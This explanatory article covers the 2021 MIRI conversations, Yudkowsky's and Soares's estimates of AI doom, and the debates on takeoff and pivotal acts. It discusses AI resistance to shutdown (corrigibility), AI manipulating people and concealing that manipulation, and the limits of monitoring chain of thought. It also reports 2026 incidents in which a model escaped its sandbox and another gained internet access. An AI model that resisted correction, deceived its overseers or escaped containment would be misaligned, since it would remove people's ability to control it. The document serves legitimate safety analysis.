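# The late-2021 MIRI conversations and Yudkowsky's public turn to deep pessimism

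## MIRI before autumn 2021, and how the conversations were held

The late-2021 MIRI conversations are a series of chat logs in which about a dozen researchers argued over how dangerous advanced AI will be and whether anyone has a workable plan for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, organised the conversations and published them between November 2021 and the end of February 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its executive director, drew most of the attention. Both told the other participants that humanity would very probably not survive.

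The participants were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Everyone in the logs took alignment seriously, but they disagreed about how hard it is and how much warning the world will get.

Readers in 2021 could reasonably wonder whether Yudkowsky and Soares had changed their minds or had just begun to speak more plainly. The answer depends on what MIRI had been trying to do and what the two men had already said in public.

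### What MIRI had tried

Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in 2000, and the community blog LessWrong in 2009, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since 2023, describes the institute's original purpose as nearly the opposite of its later one. It wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who might work on AI risk, and in 2013 it turned to mathematics.

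MIRI called this mathematics "agent foundations". A forum post titled *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* introduced its first technical agenda to the effective altruism community. In the agenda, MIRI sought agent designs that are reliable and tolerate errors, and a way to make an AI learn what to value, since nobody can write down concretely what "beneficial behavior" means. Much of the work concerned a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about and so has to reason about itself.

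One example is the Löbian obstacle. An AI that designs its own successor would ideally be able to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. So an AI using such a system cannot prove in general that the conclusions of a successor that reasons by the same rules are true.

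Another was corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. Whatever its goal, an AI makes no further progress on it once switched off, so an AI that picks its actions by how well they serve its goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off. If it is rewarded for accepting shutdown, it may instead try to get itself shut down. MIRI's researchers stated this problem early but did not solve it.

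They did get results on other questions, including logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can sensibly assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. None of this work was meant for engineers to use. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the aim as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Infinity confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but an ordinary student today can think about it clearly because later mathematicians clarified the concept. MIRI hoped to clarify concepts like "optimization" and "aiming" in the same way before anybody built an AGI.

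In 2017 MIRI opened a second line of research alongside its old agenda, announcing in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that its view of the strategic landscape had changed. The new research addressed how modern AI is built. Nearly all current systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers in small steps, each in a direction that reduces its errors. Soares compared this with evolution, which also worked in small steps. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. By analogy, training a large system to achieve X gives no assurance that the resulting system will have X as its goal. MIRI therefore sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that people could understand and steer from the start. Its staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular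 with logicians, and Soares warned that the resulting programs would not be able to do tasks like classifying images any time soon.

Hardly anyone outside MIRI saw this work. In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results stayed internal unless someone decided to release them. Soares argued that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to vet each idea for publication, and that half-formed notes would not help outsiders much. He also worried that a real theory of how to aim an optimiser might help people build stronger ones. He conceded that secrecy would mean fewer recruits, less outside criticism and probably fewer donations.

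Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (21 December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know why it had failed, but listed poor execution, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the underlying theory as possible reasons. Part of the problem was that the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought remained before AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old lines of research, and others explored other directions.

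Money does not seem to have been the problem. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. Because the research was secret, outsiders had to rely on Soares's account of how good it was and how badly it had gone. The failure is decent evidence about why he and Yudkowsky lost hope, but much weaker evidence that alignment is intractable, since one small group's unpublished approach could fail for any of the reasons Soares listed.

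In the same update, MIRI wrote that its research leadership "remains quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals that we have seen". Losing faith in their own approach had not made them think better of anyone else's.

### What Yudkowsky had said about the odds

Yudkowsky expected disaster from new technology long before 2021. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) collects some of his early forecasts. In an essay he last revised in 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would by default destroy humanity. His remedy was to build a superintelligence first, and in 2001 he thought his own team might do so by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel chose these examples to show overconfidence and admits that a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky, but they do show that he already feared disaster and,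 at that time, had a plan to prevent it.

There are few numerical estimates from this period. In 2011 Yudkowsky argued with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan in the comments on a blog by the mathematical physicist John Baez, part of a wider dispute that LessWrong readers took up in *What To Do*. He wrote that the odds of badly done AI wiping out humanity were "easily larger than 10%", and that a good argument for a figure under 1% would make him drop the subject and work on something else. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky has since recalled that his actual estimate in the early 2010s was "around the 50% range". The two statements are compatible, because the 10% was a lower bound offered to someone who thought the danger negligible, but the first gave readers little reason to expect an estimate as high as 50%.

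In 2016 Yudkowsky was gloomy but not hopeless. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that outcomes are "not good by default" but "can be made good", given hard work that the key actors might have no immediate incentive to do. He said it was a "fond dream" that MIRI's worries would turn out to be unnecessary.

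The next dated statement is a bet, and it is easy to read too much into it. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Suppose the world survives with probability p and Yudkowsky discounts future money at a yearly rate r. Over thirteen years he comes out ahead on average if

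p < (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

If r is zero, Yudkowsky gains only if he thinks survival is less than 50 per cent likely. If r is 5.5 per cent, the right-hand side is about 1, so the terms suit him even if he is sure the world will be fine. Caplan regarded the deal as mainly a bet on interest rates. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his, and that he wanted Caplan's luck on humanity's side. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but acknowledged that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

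MIRI's tone in 2018 was the most hopeful of the later period. Soares called the institute's goal "difficult, but possible", and thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time. He listed Yudkowsky among those who saw the work as having "a significant chance of boosting humanity's survival odds". That claim comes from a recruitment pitch, and someone could believe it while thinking the odds poor. Even so, it is hard to imagine either man endorsing it three years later.

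As far as the record shows, the estimate of the danger was high throughout, but the expectation that MIRI's own research might avert it had given way by December 2020, nine months before the conversations. MIRI had said so publicly by then, in a strategy update that gave no probabilities. Yudkowsky also became more candid. Häggström (2024) writes that he began "to open up publicly about his dark view" in 2021, which suggests he already held that view. There are too few dated numbers to settle how much of the change was in belief and how much was in candour. The shortage is partly deliberate, because Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of trading such figures. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he complains that he spent two decades asking people to stop trading invented AI timelines, only for them to start trading probabilities of doom.

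### The record

MIRI's leaders had no research plan of their own to defend, and they spent part of 2021 and 2022 talking to other people who worked on the problem. The first of the published conversations took place in early September 2021, in an online chat room built for anonymous discussion. MIRI released it on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Yudkowsky answered under his own name. Everyone else appeared as "Anonymous", so readers cannot tell whether two successive questions came from the same person. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI knew who had sent which message. He asked the invitees to say only what they actually thought, and told them that MIRI might publish parts of the chat. The published version is lightly edited and partly redacted.

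The longer debates ran on Discord, a group-chat service, under the speakers' own names. MIRI's index gives these dates, all in 2021:

| Dates | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How hard alignment is |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How AI capabilities grow |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Takeoff speeds |
| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI would think |
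| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | AI progress |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Trend lines and economic impact |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Early prototypes and concrete predictions |
| 23 September – 2 October | Open discussion | Forecasting technology in general |
| 25 September | Ngo and others | Ngo's own view of alignment |
| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Scientific reasoning in AI |
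| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions, human intelligence |
| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | How alignment fails |

In the field, "takeoff" means the transition from modest AI to AI that transforms the world. A hard takeoff is sudden, while a soft takeoff is gradual and has large economic effects along the way. Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be hard, and Christiano argued that it would be soft.

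Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI, as did Beth Barnes, who took a smaller part. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI earlier that year and was running the Alignment Research Center, a new nonprofit. Rohin Shah was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Carl Shulman was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky co-led and that had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, well over half of what MIRI received that year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in AI companies and donated to safety research. Rob Bensinger, like Soares and Yudkowsky, was on MIRI's staff. None of them doubted that AI could be catastrophic, so the logs contain little argument for that view.

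*2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting the series. MIRI left the substance alone but fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, moved some messages so that replies followed questions, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited. The series also includes the running summaries that Ngo and Soares wrote as they went, and a long essay by Yudkowsky on forecasting AGI. MIRI released the last logs on 28 February 2022 and invited questions on LessWrong for 2 March, when Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah were due to answer.

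The raw format can make Yudkowsky look evasive, as he admitted in a note at the head of the first log, his exchange with Ngo on 5 September. Ngo had come with questions, but Yudkowsky kept addressing his own guesses about where Ngo's real objection lay. He also asked readers not to summarise the dialogue by calling any reply his "main" idea or "primary" argument. He accepted "Eliezer replied that", which records what happened, but not "Eliezer's main reply is", which requires guessing what he thinks. He chooses his arguments according to where the other person is stuck. Years earlier he had spent such conversations arguing that superintelligence was possible at all, which nobody on the Discord server needed to hear. The space he gives an argument in the logs is therefore a poor guide to how important he thinks it is.

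## What Yudkowsky and Soares said about the odds and the labs, September 2021

Yudkowsky gave no probability of survival in the September chat. When an invitee asked how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate their work, he said he didn't know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. His remaining hope was a "miracle", by which he meant a favourable surprise showing that he was wrong about part of the problem.

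Yudkowsky came closest to giving a number on 9 September, in a comment on Ngo's summary of their first debate. Ngo had written that alignment techniques would not be good enough. Yudkowsky objected that a flat prediction of failure amounted to lying down and dying. He meant that humanity was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving" on its current course or anything near it. The phrase describes how far existing efforts fell short, not the probability of survival. Two people could agree on the shortfall and still give different odds, depending on how often they expect miracles.

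### The scenario

Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to build the first AGI. He pictured a system that would become more capable when its owner gave it more computing power. For a long time, nobody would be able to align it well enough to increase that power much without killing everyone. DeepMind might have the sense to hold back, but China or France might immediately steal the code and run it with more computing power. Failing that, another group would have its own AGI about a year later. If that group was Anthropic, it might hold back too. After about two years, the technology would reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal from one another. Yudkowsky expected that even if the first three owners showed restraint, a fourth would not, and everyone would die.

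A careful lab could prevent this only by using its own AGI to stop everyone else, and Yudkowsky thought that any AGI powerful enough to do that would be deadly if misaligned. So the lab would have to align a dangerous system before its rivals caught up. He estimated that they would catch up in three months to two years, and he expected alignment to take longer.

One invitee said that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could simply agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky called it a technical problem. He argued that a handful of cooperating labs could not stop the fourth owner, and that several major governments could not either unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but he did not believe Earth would ever do so. His classification therefore depends on a political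 forecast, and anyone who thinks a worldwide halt is achievable can accept every step of the scenario and still call it a coordination problem.

Another invitee argued that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so rivals should be open to persuasion. Yudkowsky replied that many of them would be eager to build one because they thought it would be exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. After the researcher Andrew Critch warned him that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, Yudkowsky added a preface. He wrote there that some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, but that he worried about the stage after the technology had spread beyond them.

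The lag between leaders and followers can now be measured, at least for existing models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best commercial models with "open-weight" ones, which anybody can download and run. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose data is private.

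All of these figures fall within Yudkowsky's range, and the followers did not need spies to catch up. This is decent evidence for his view of how quickly capabilities spread, but weaker evidence for his view of AGI, because a lab whose AGI speeds up its own research might get further ahead of the others. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer. None of this is evidence for or against the other half of the claim, that alignment takes longer than the lag.

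### Soares's numbers

Soares gave his probabilities in reply to Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith had broken the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied them. The result was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low.

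Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises. In it, powerful AI that plans and understands the value of power becomes feasible by 2070; aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned system that still looks attractive to deploy; and the misaligned systems disempower humanity. Soares's estimates were

0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Soares had less hope of survival if AGI arrived by 2070 than his overall figure of 77% suggests. If the technology is ready by then, his other two premises multiply to about 90%. Of the 23 points left for survival, 15 come from the chance that it is not ready by 2070, and Soares told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if AGI came after that date.

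He then tried the six premises, choosing numbers off the cuff:

| Premise, given the ones above it | Soares |
|---|---|
| Powerful planning AI is feasible by 2070 | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 100% |
| Alignment is much harder than building an attractive misaligned system | 90% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 95% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 95% |
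| The result is an existential catastrophe | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 69%** |

Soares thought both totals were too low, partly because some disasters would not fit the premises, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. He also blamed the method, which he called the multi-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half, so an argument with n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's remedy was to let later estimates become extreme. If the first few steps of a forecast come true, the forecaster probably understood the situation, so the remaining steps deserve more confidence than they did at the start.

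Carlsmith had restated his argument as a case for survival, partly to guard against framing effects, but in that version humanity survives if any one premise fails. Soares replied that survival also requires several things to go right at once. As an illustration, he supposed that it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

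Carlsmith answered that some arguments do have many independent parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thought three premises were close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard and people have to fail at it. He said the survival example depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions, and it might survive without one of them.

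Carlsmith has the stronger argument, but only about the method. His three-premise and six-premise versions both came to about 5%, so the number of steps cannot explain much of his total. Soares's estimate fell by only eight percentage points when he doubled the number of steps. They disagreed about the world. Carlsmith guessed that he was somewhat more hopeful than Soares on many questions, and that these differences added up.

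One of those questions was how much time people will have to practise. Soares expected alignment to be too hard to finish between the first AGI and the first reckless deployment, though he did not expect it to be the hardest technical problem in history. He compared hoping otherwise about the timing to hoping that one's code has no bugs. Carlsmith expected researchers to have years to work with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also expected deployment in limited settings where people could see what went wrong and pull back, and gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems mostly do what their makers train them to do.

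They also disagreed about warning shots, meaning AI disasters that alarm everyone but leave people able to respond. Soares expected few of them, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to one able to kill everybody. He also expected society to waste any it got. COVID-19 had been a warning about pandemics that cost ten trillion dollars, yet he was ready to bet that governments would not end gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though only a few academics had a stake in it. AI would have the support of enormous businesses. He could imagine engineers catching a system drawing up plans to kill all humans and retraining it until the plans no longer showed.

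Carlsmith found the pandemic example "fairly compelling", but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that lab leaders who saw such a plan would do far more than retrain. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could readily imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but didn't expect one because it would require an AI able to kill 50 million people but not everyone.

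### The labs

Yudkowsky judged the labs largely by whether they could keep a secret. He regarded the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up when they publish for status and higher salaries. He thought a result kept quiet within a lab uses up the least time, and releasing the finished model uses up the most. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers work in sealed groups, publish nothing and still win promotion. He thought keeping results inside the company would not be enough, because if 150 people know an idea, some of them will discuss it over a beer, and every system administrator can copy the code. If labs waited to become secretive until AGI was obviously near, outsiders would already have almost everything they needed.

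He was harshest about OpenAI, whose founding idea of openness he considered close to the worst possible strategy. Many of the people there who understood this had left, and he joked that he would think better of the company if it renamed itself "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in the original mission. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded that year, looked to him like a "package deal". He would have liked to work with five particular people there, isolated from everyone else, but doubted that Anthropic had time for him or much interest in anything beyond scaling up existing kinds of model. He had not ruled out Redwood Research, an alignment group a few months old, though it had not yet shown it could build anything as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One invitee thought the arrangement he wanted was quite feasible, since money can buy computing power and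 five trustworthy people should not be impossible to find.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 does not fit easily with that low opinion. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules call "Critical". The pause covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and was to last two weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research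 model gained limited internet access.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause across rival labs at a staff meeting, though agreement might be hard to reach. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that on 18 November OpenAI set out new safeguards for models in development. The company trains these models without an internet connection and can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

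Soares had predicted that a warning shot probably wouldn't "even make a dent" in the momentum of AI research. The events of 2026 did make a small one, after incidents far smaller than the trillion-dollar disasters he had in mind. But a lab with a three-month lead over the models anyone can download can stop for two weeks and still be ahead of them when it resumes. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on what happens when a lab would lose its lead by being cautious, and on the least careful owner of the technology. One company's short pauses don't show how a lab would act under that pressure or what the least careful owner would do.

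### The research programmes

Yudkowsky thought that nearly everyone in AI safety was avoiding the field's central hard problems. He said that researchers like projects that will succeed and produce a paper, which rules out real research. He described most of the output as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", and expected more money to produce more of the same. An invitee objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky, who might have agreed if there were decades to work with, guessed that the invitee expected more time and an easier problem than he did.

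Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. Paul Christiano was trying to find foundational ideas. He thought Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but that ten more people like him might make progress. Stuart Armstrong had helped to formalise the problem of getting an AI to accept shutdown. Jessica Taylor, at MIRI, had devised quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the better options instead of pursuing the single best one.

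Yudkowsky also respected Chris Olah, a leading researcher in interpretability, but predicted that he would get "far too little done far too late". Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. Yudkowsky expected that when AGI arrived, they would be able to point to an interesting pattern in layer 47 and still not know whether the system was plotting to kill them.

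A fair test of this forecast would be whether a lab can discover a model's intentions from its internals when the model hides them in everything it writes. Passing the test with a current model would show that the method can work in principle, but not that it will be ready for an AGI, which may think in less familiar ways and be better at concealment. OpenAI's August 2026 statement lists among its safeguards wider monitoring of "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out on its way to an answer. This monitoring helps only if the written reasoning is honest and complete, an assumption Olah's work tries to avoid. A lab can use both methods, so OpenAI's choice is weak evidence about how far interpretability has come.

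Yudkowsky was equally doubtful about having people check an AI's work with help from other AIs, an approach known as scalable oversight. An AI that could save the world might have to design molecular machines, and no human can look at a DNA sequence and tell what the resulting proteins will do. One invitee suggested that people could check the AI's arguments for a design instead. Yudkowsky replied that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write arguments that fool its readers, so people would need a reason to trust it before reading them. The invitee explained that the plan involved no superintelligence. People would work out the design in small steps that they know how to check, using weaker AIs to speed up each step. Yudkowsky answered that this route might take the equivalent of 50 years of ordinary research, and that long before then somebody would end the world with stolen code that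 did things the easy way. If competitors were further behind, this objection would be much weaker.

One invitee said that designers should remove any strong impulse to manipulate people, even in mildly powerful systems. Yudkowsky doubted that this would last, though neither side had an experiment to support its view. He argued that if someone trains a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts and then makes it far more intelligent, its general grasp of arithmetic will probably override the patch. He expected the same of an AI trained, while weak, not to manipulate people. An invitee answered that a useful system would need deeper patches than that to begin with, and that a system which seemed to follow human wishes was very unlikely to turn on people suddenly at some higher level of ability, and would show signs beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that manipulating people and hiding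 it are both useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner would come up with both.

The most detailed alternative came from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who let MIRI name him. He proposed that nobody should run a powerful AI without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within safe limits. Checking a proof takes little computation, and an early AI prover could already prove 56% of the theorems in Metamath, a formal library that covers roughly an undergraduate degree. Special hardware would block any program that lacked a proof. The limits would be very strict at first, and Omohundro believed most valuable uses of AI, such as designing proteins, could fit inside them.

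Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would say. Engineers can prove that the rounding errors in a neural network stay small, but rounding errors were not the danger. Nobody knew how to state "this system is not trying to harm people" as a property of billions of unlabelled numbers. Omohundro offered the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. That rule is easy to formalise because it concerns the robot's location, but a rule against deceiving the family is much harder. Omohundro admitted that he was still not sure how to constrain a system's use of language, which is a large gap in the plan, since GPT-3 produced only text.

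## The debates with Ngo, Christiano and Cotra, September to November 2021

Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued for hours on 5 and 8 September about whether the first AGIs could safely help align their successors. Ngo hoped these systems would not need the proofs Omohundro wanted, which would show that a powerful AI would stay within safe limits. He expected the first AGIs to be very good at science without having much drive to pursue goals in the world, so they could do most of the work of aligning their successors. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to do that work would already be dangerous.

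### Whether a useful AI has to be dangerous

Yudkowsky expected the first lab to have a short lead over its rivals. Before they caught up, he argued, it would have to carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people could do this without superhuman AI, he reasoned, they could do it now, and he knew of no such action. The AI would therefore have to find a plan that people can't. It would do this by searching over possible courses of action and choosing those whose outcomes score highest. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism, using the word for a way of planning rather than the ethical theory. An AI that plans this way would by default resist correction, which is the corrigibility problem that MIRI had not managed to solve.

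Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "melt all GPUs". An AI would design tiny self-copying machines that would spread through the open air, destroy every GPU (the kind of chip companies use to train AI), and do nothing else. He used the example to show how powerful an adequate act would have to be and how far outside acceptable politics it would fall, but he did not plan to carry it out. He had another act in mind that he thought it would be easier to align an AI to perform, but he did not say what it was.

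Ngo suggested two gentler acts. AI might help the United States and China monitor every AGI project, so that they could work on a joint one without fear of cheating. Or it might produce evidence of the danger strong enough to make world leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky replied that if governments did agree to some form of monitoring, it would fail once the know-how spread. He thought persuading the leaders would take superhuman skill at manipulating people, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align. Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". He had a point, because the argument assumes that no weaker act would be enough, and that is largely a judgement about politics. Ngo felt that he had more to offer on cognition than on geopolitics, so they examined this assumption much less closely than the rest of the argument.

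Yudkowsky argued that an AI with the skills for a pivotal act would by default also have the skills that make it dangerous. He did not say that separating them was impossible, but he did not know how to do it. He compared it to asking for a system that drives red cars superbly but cannot drive blue ones. The two tasks have so much in common that training a system for the first also teaches it the second. Evolution selected early humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants.

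Soares used a laser analogy to explain why correction is a particular problem. In a plan that achieves something very difficult, the steps reinforce one another like the photons in a laser beam. A laser that must hit a small, distant target in all conditions also needs ways to refocus in fog and get around mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down are like the fog, and people who try to change its direction are like the mirrors. The AI's designers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they put up themselves. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days proposing designs for an AI that would accept shutdown without steering people towards shutting it down, and every design failed.

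Ngo replied that humans seek power partly because they evolved in an environment where they had to survive all day among rivals, and that evolution hardly selected them for science. An AI that learned mainly from scientific problems might therefore become far better than people at science while staying poor at taking over the world. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning, but it showed little sign of having goals and became incoherent when it ran for long. Ngo did not expect an AI to learn to stay on task for a month unless someone trained it to.

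Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. But he did not think alignment research was much like mathematics. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI doing alignment research would also have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines. Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

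Experience since 2021 supports Ngo and Yudkowsky on different points. Ngo had pictured an AI that works coherently for a few hours or days but not for a week or a month. Companies had every reason to build AI that could work for longer, and they did, so that limit was not much of a safeguard. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes porting about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Ngo was right, though, that useful research would come first. AI now does a good deal of it, and the worst known incidents are things like the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, not attempts to take over the world. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that these systems still can't perform a pivotal act, so his claim has not been tested yet.

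On 14 September Ngo raised a broader objection, based on Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. In the years that followed, AI became much more capable without improving itself, largely because researchers gave it more computing power. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had trusted one powerful idea too much in 2008 and was now doing the same with consequentialism. Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was right about what happens once an AI is capable enough, but that more boring advances had come first.

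That answer leaves much of Ngo's objection unanswered, since something else could again happen first. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise was quite possible, but saw no reason to expect one that would help in this way. He also said repeatedly that he could not get his idea of consequentialism across in conversation, and that people would need homework exercises he did not know how to write. If he is right, other people cannot easily check the most important step in his argument. When Ngo asked how likely it was that a miracle would save humanity, Yudkowsky said he would probably not publish a number, but agreed that it was less than 10%. This was blunter than his remark about an "order of magnitude" five days earlier.

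In November Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah discussed whether an AI's alignment will carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do. Yudkowsky expected the abilities to carry over much further. He compared this to humans, whose ingenuity carried over to new situations while the goal of passing on genes did not. Shah accepted that this could happen with AI but was much less confident that it would.

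### How fast AI will take off

Ngo's plan needs time between the first useful AI and the first dangerous one, and Paul Christiano expected that gap to last years. He had made a testable forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the 3–4% that Christiano gave as the current rate, doubling takes about twenty years. His "soft" takeoff would still be far faster than any growth the world economy has known.

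On 14 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how AI would affect economic growth. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". One of his reasons was regulation. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that almost all the delay came from getting permission to sell it. Governments also restrict house-building and migration, so he expected AI to add little to output until it was clever enough to get around governments altogether.

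He also argued that a technology can be nearly complete and still nearly useless. His example was chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. He expected self-improvement to have a threshold too, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations, but if the factor is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

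Christiano replied that AI would not cross such a threshold all at once. He said that before anyone had an AI that could improve itself explosively in two hours, someone would have one that would take two years. When Ajeya Cotra joined them the following week, she pointed out that Yudkowsky also thought two years was possible. The three then narrowed the dispute to whether the slower system would clearly arrive more than two years before the faster one.

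Christiano and Yudkowsky both argued from history. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aircraft or solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was describing something like nuclear weapons, the most abrupt case Christiano could find. Yudkowsky said the Wright brothers' aeroplane was just as good an example for his view, but Christiano answered that the aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered.

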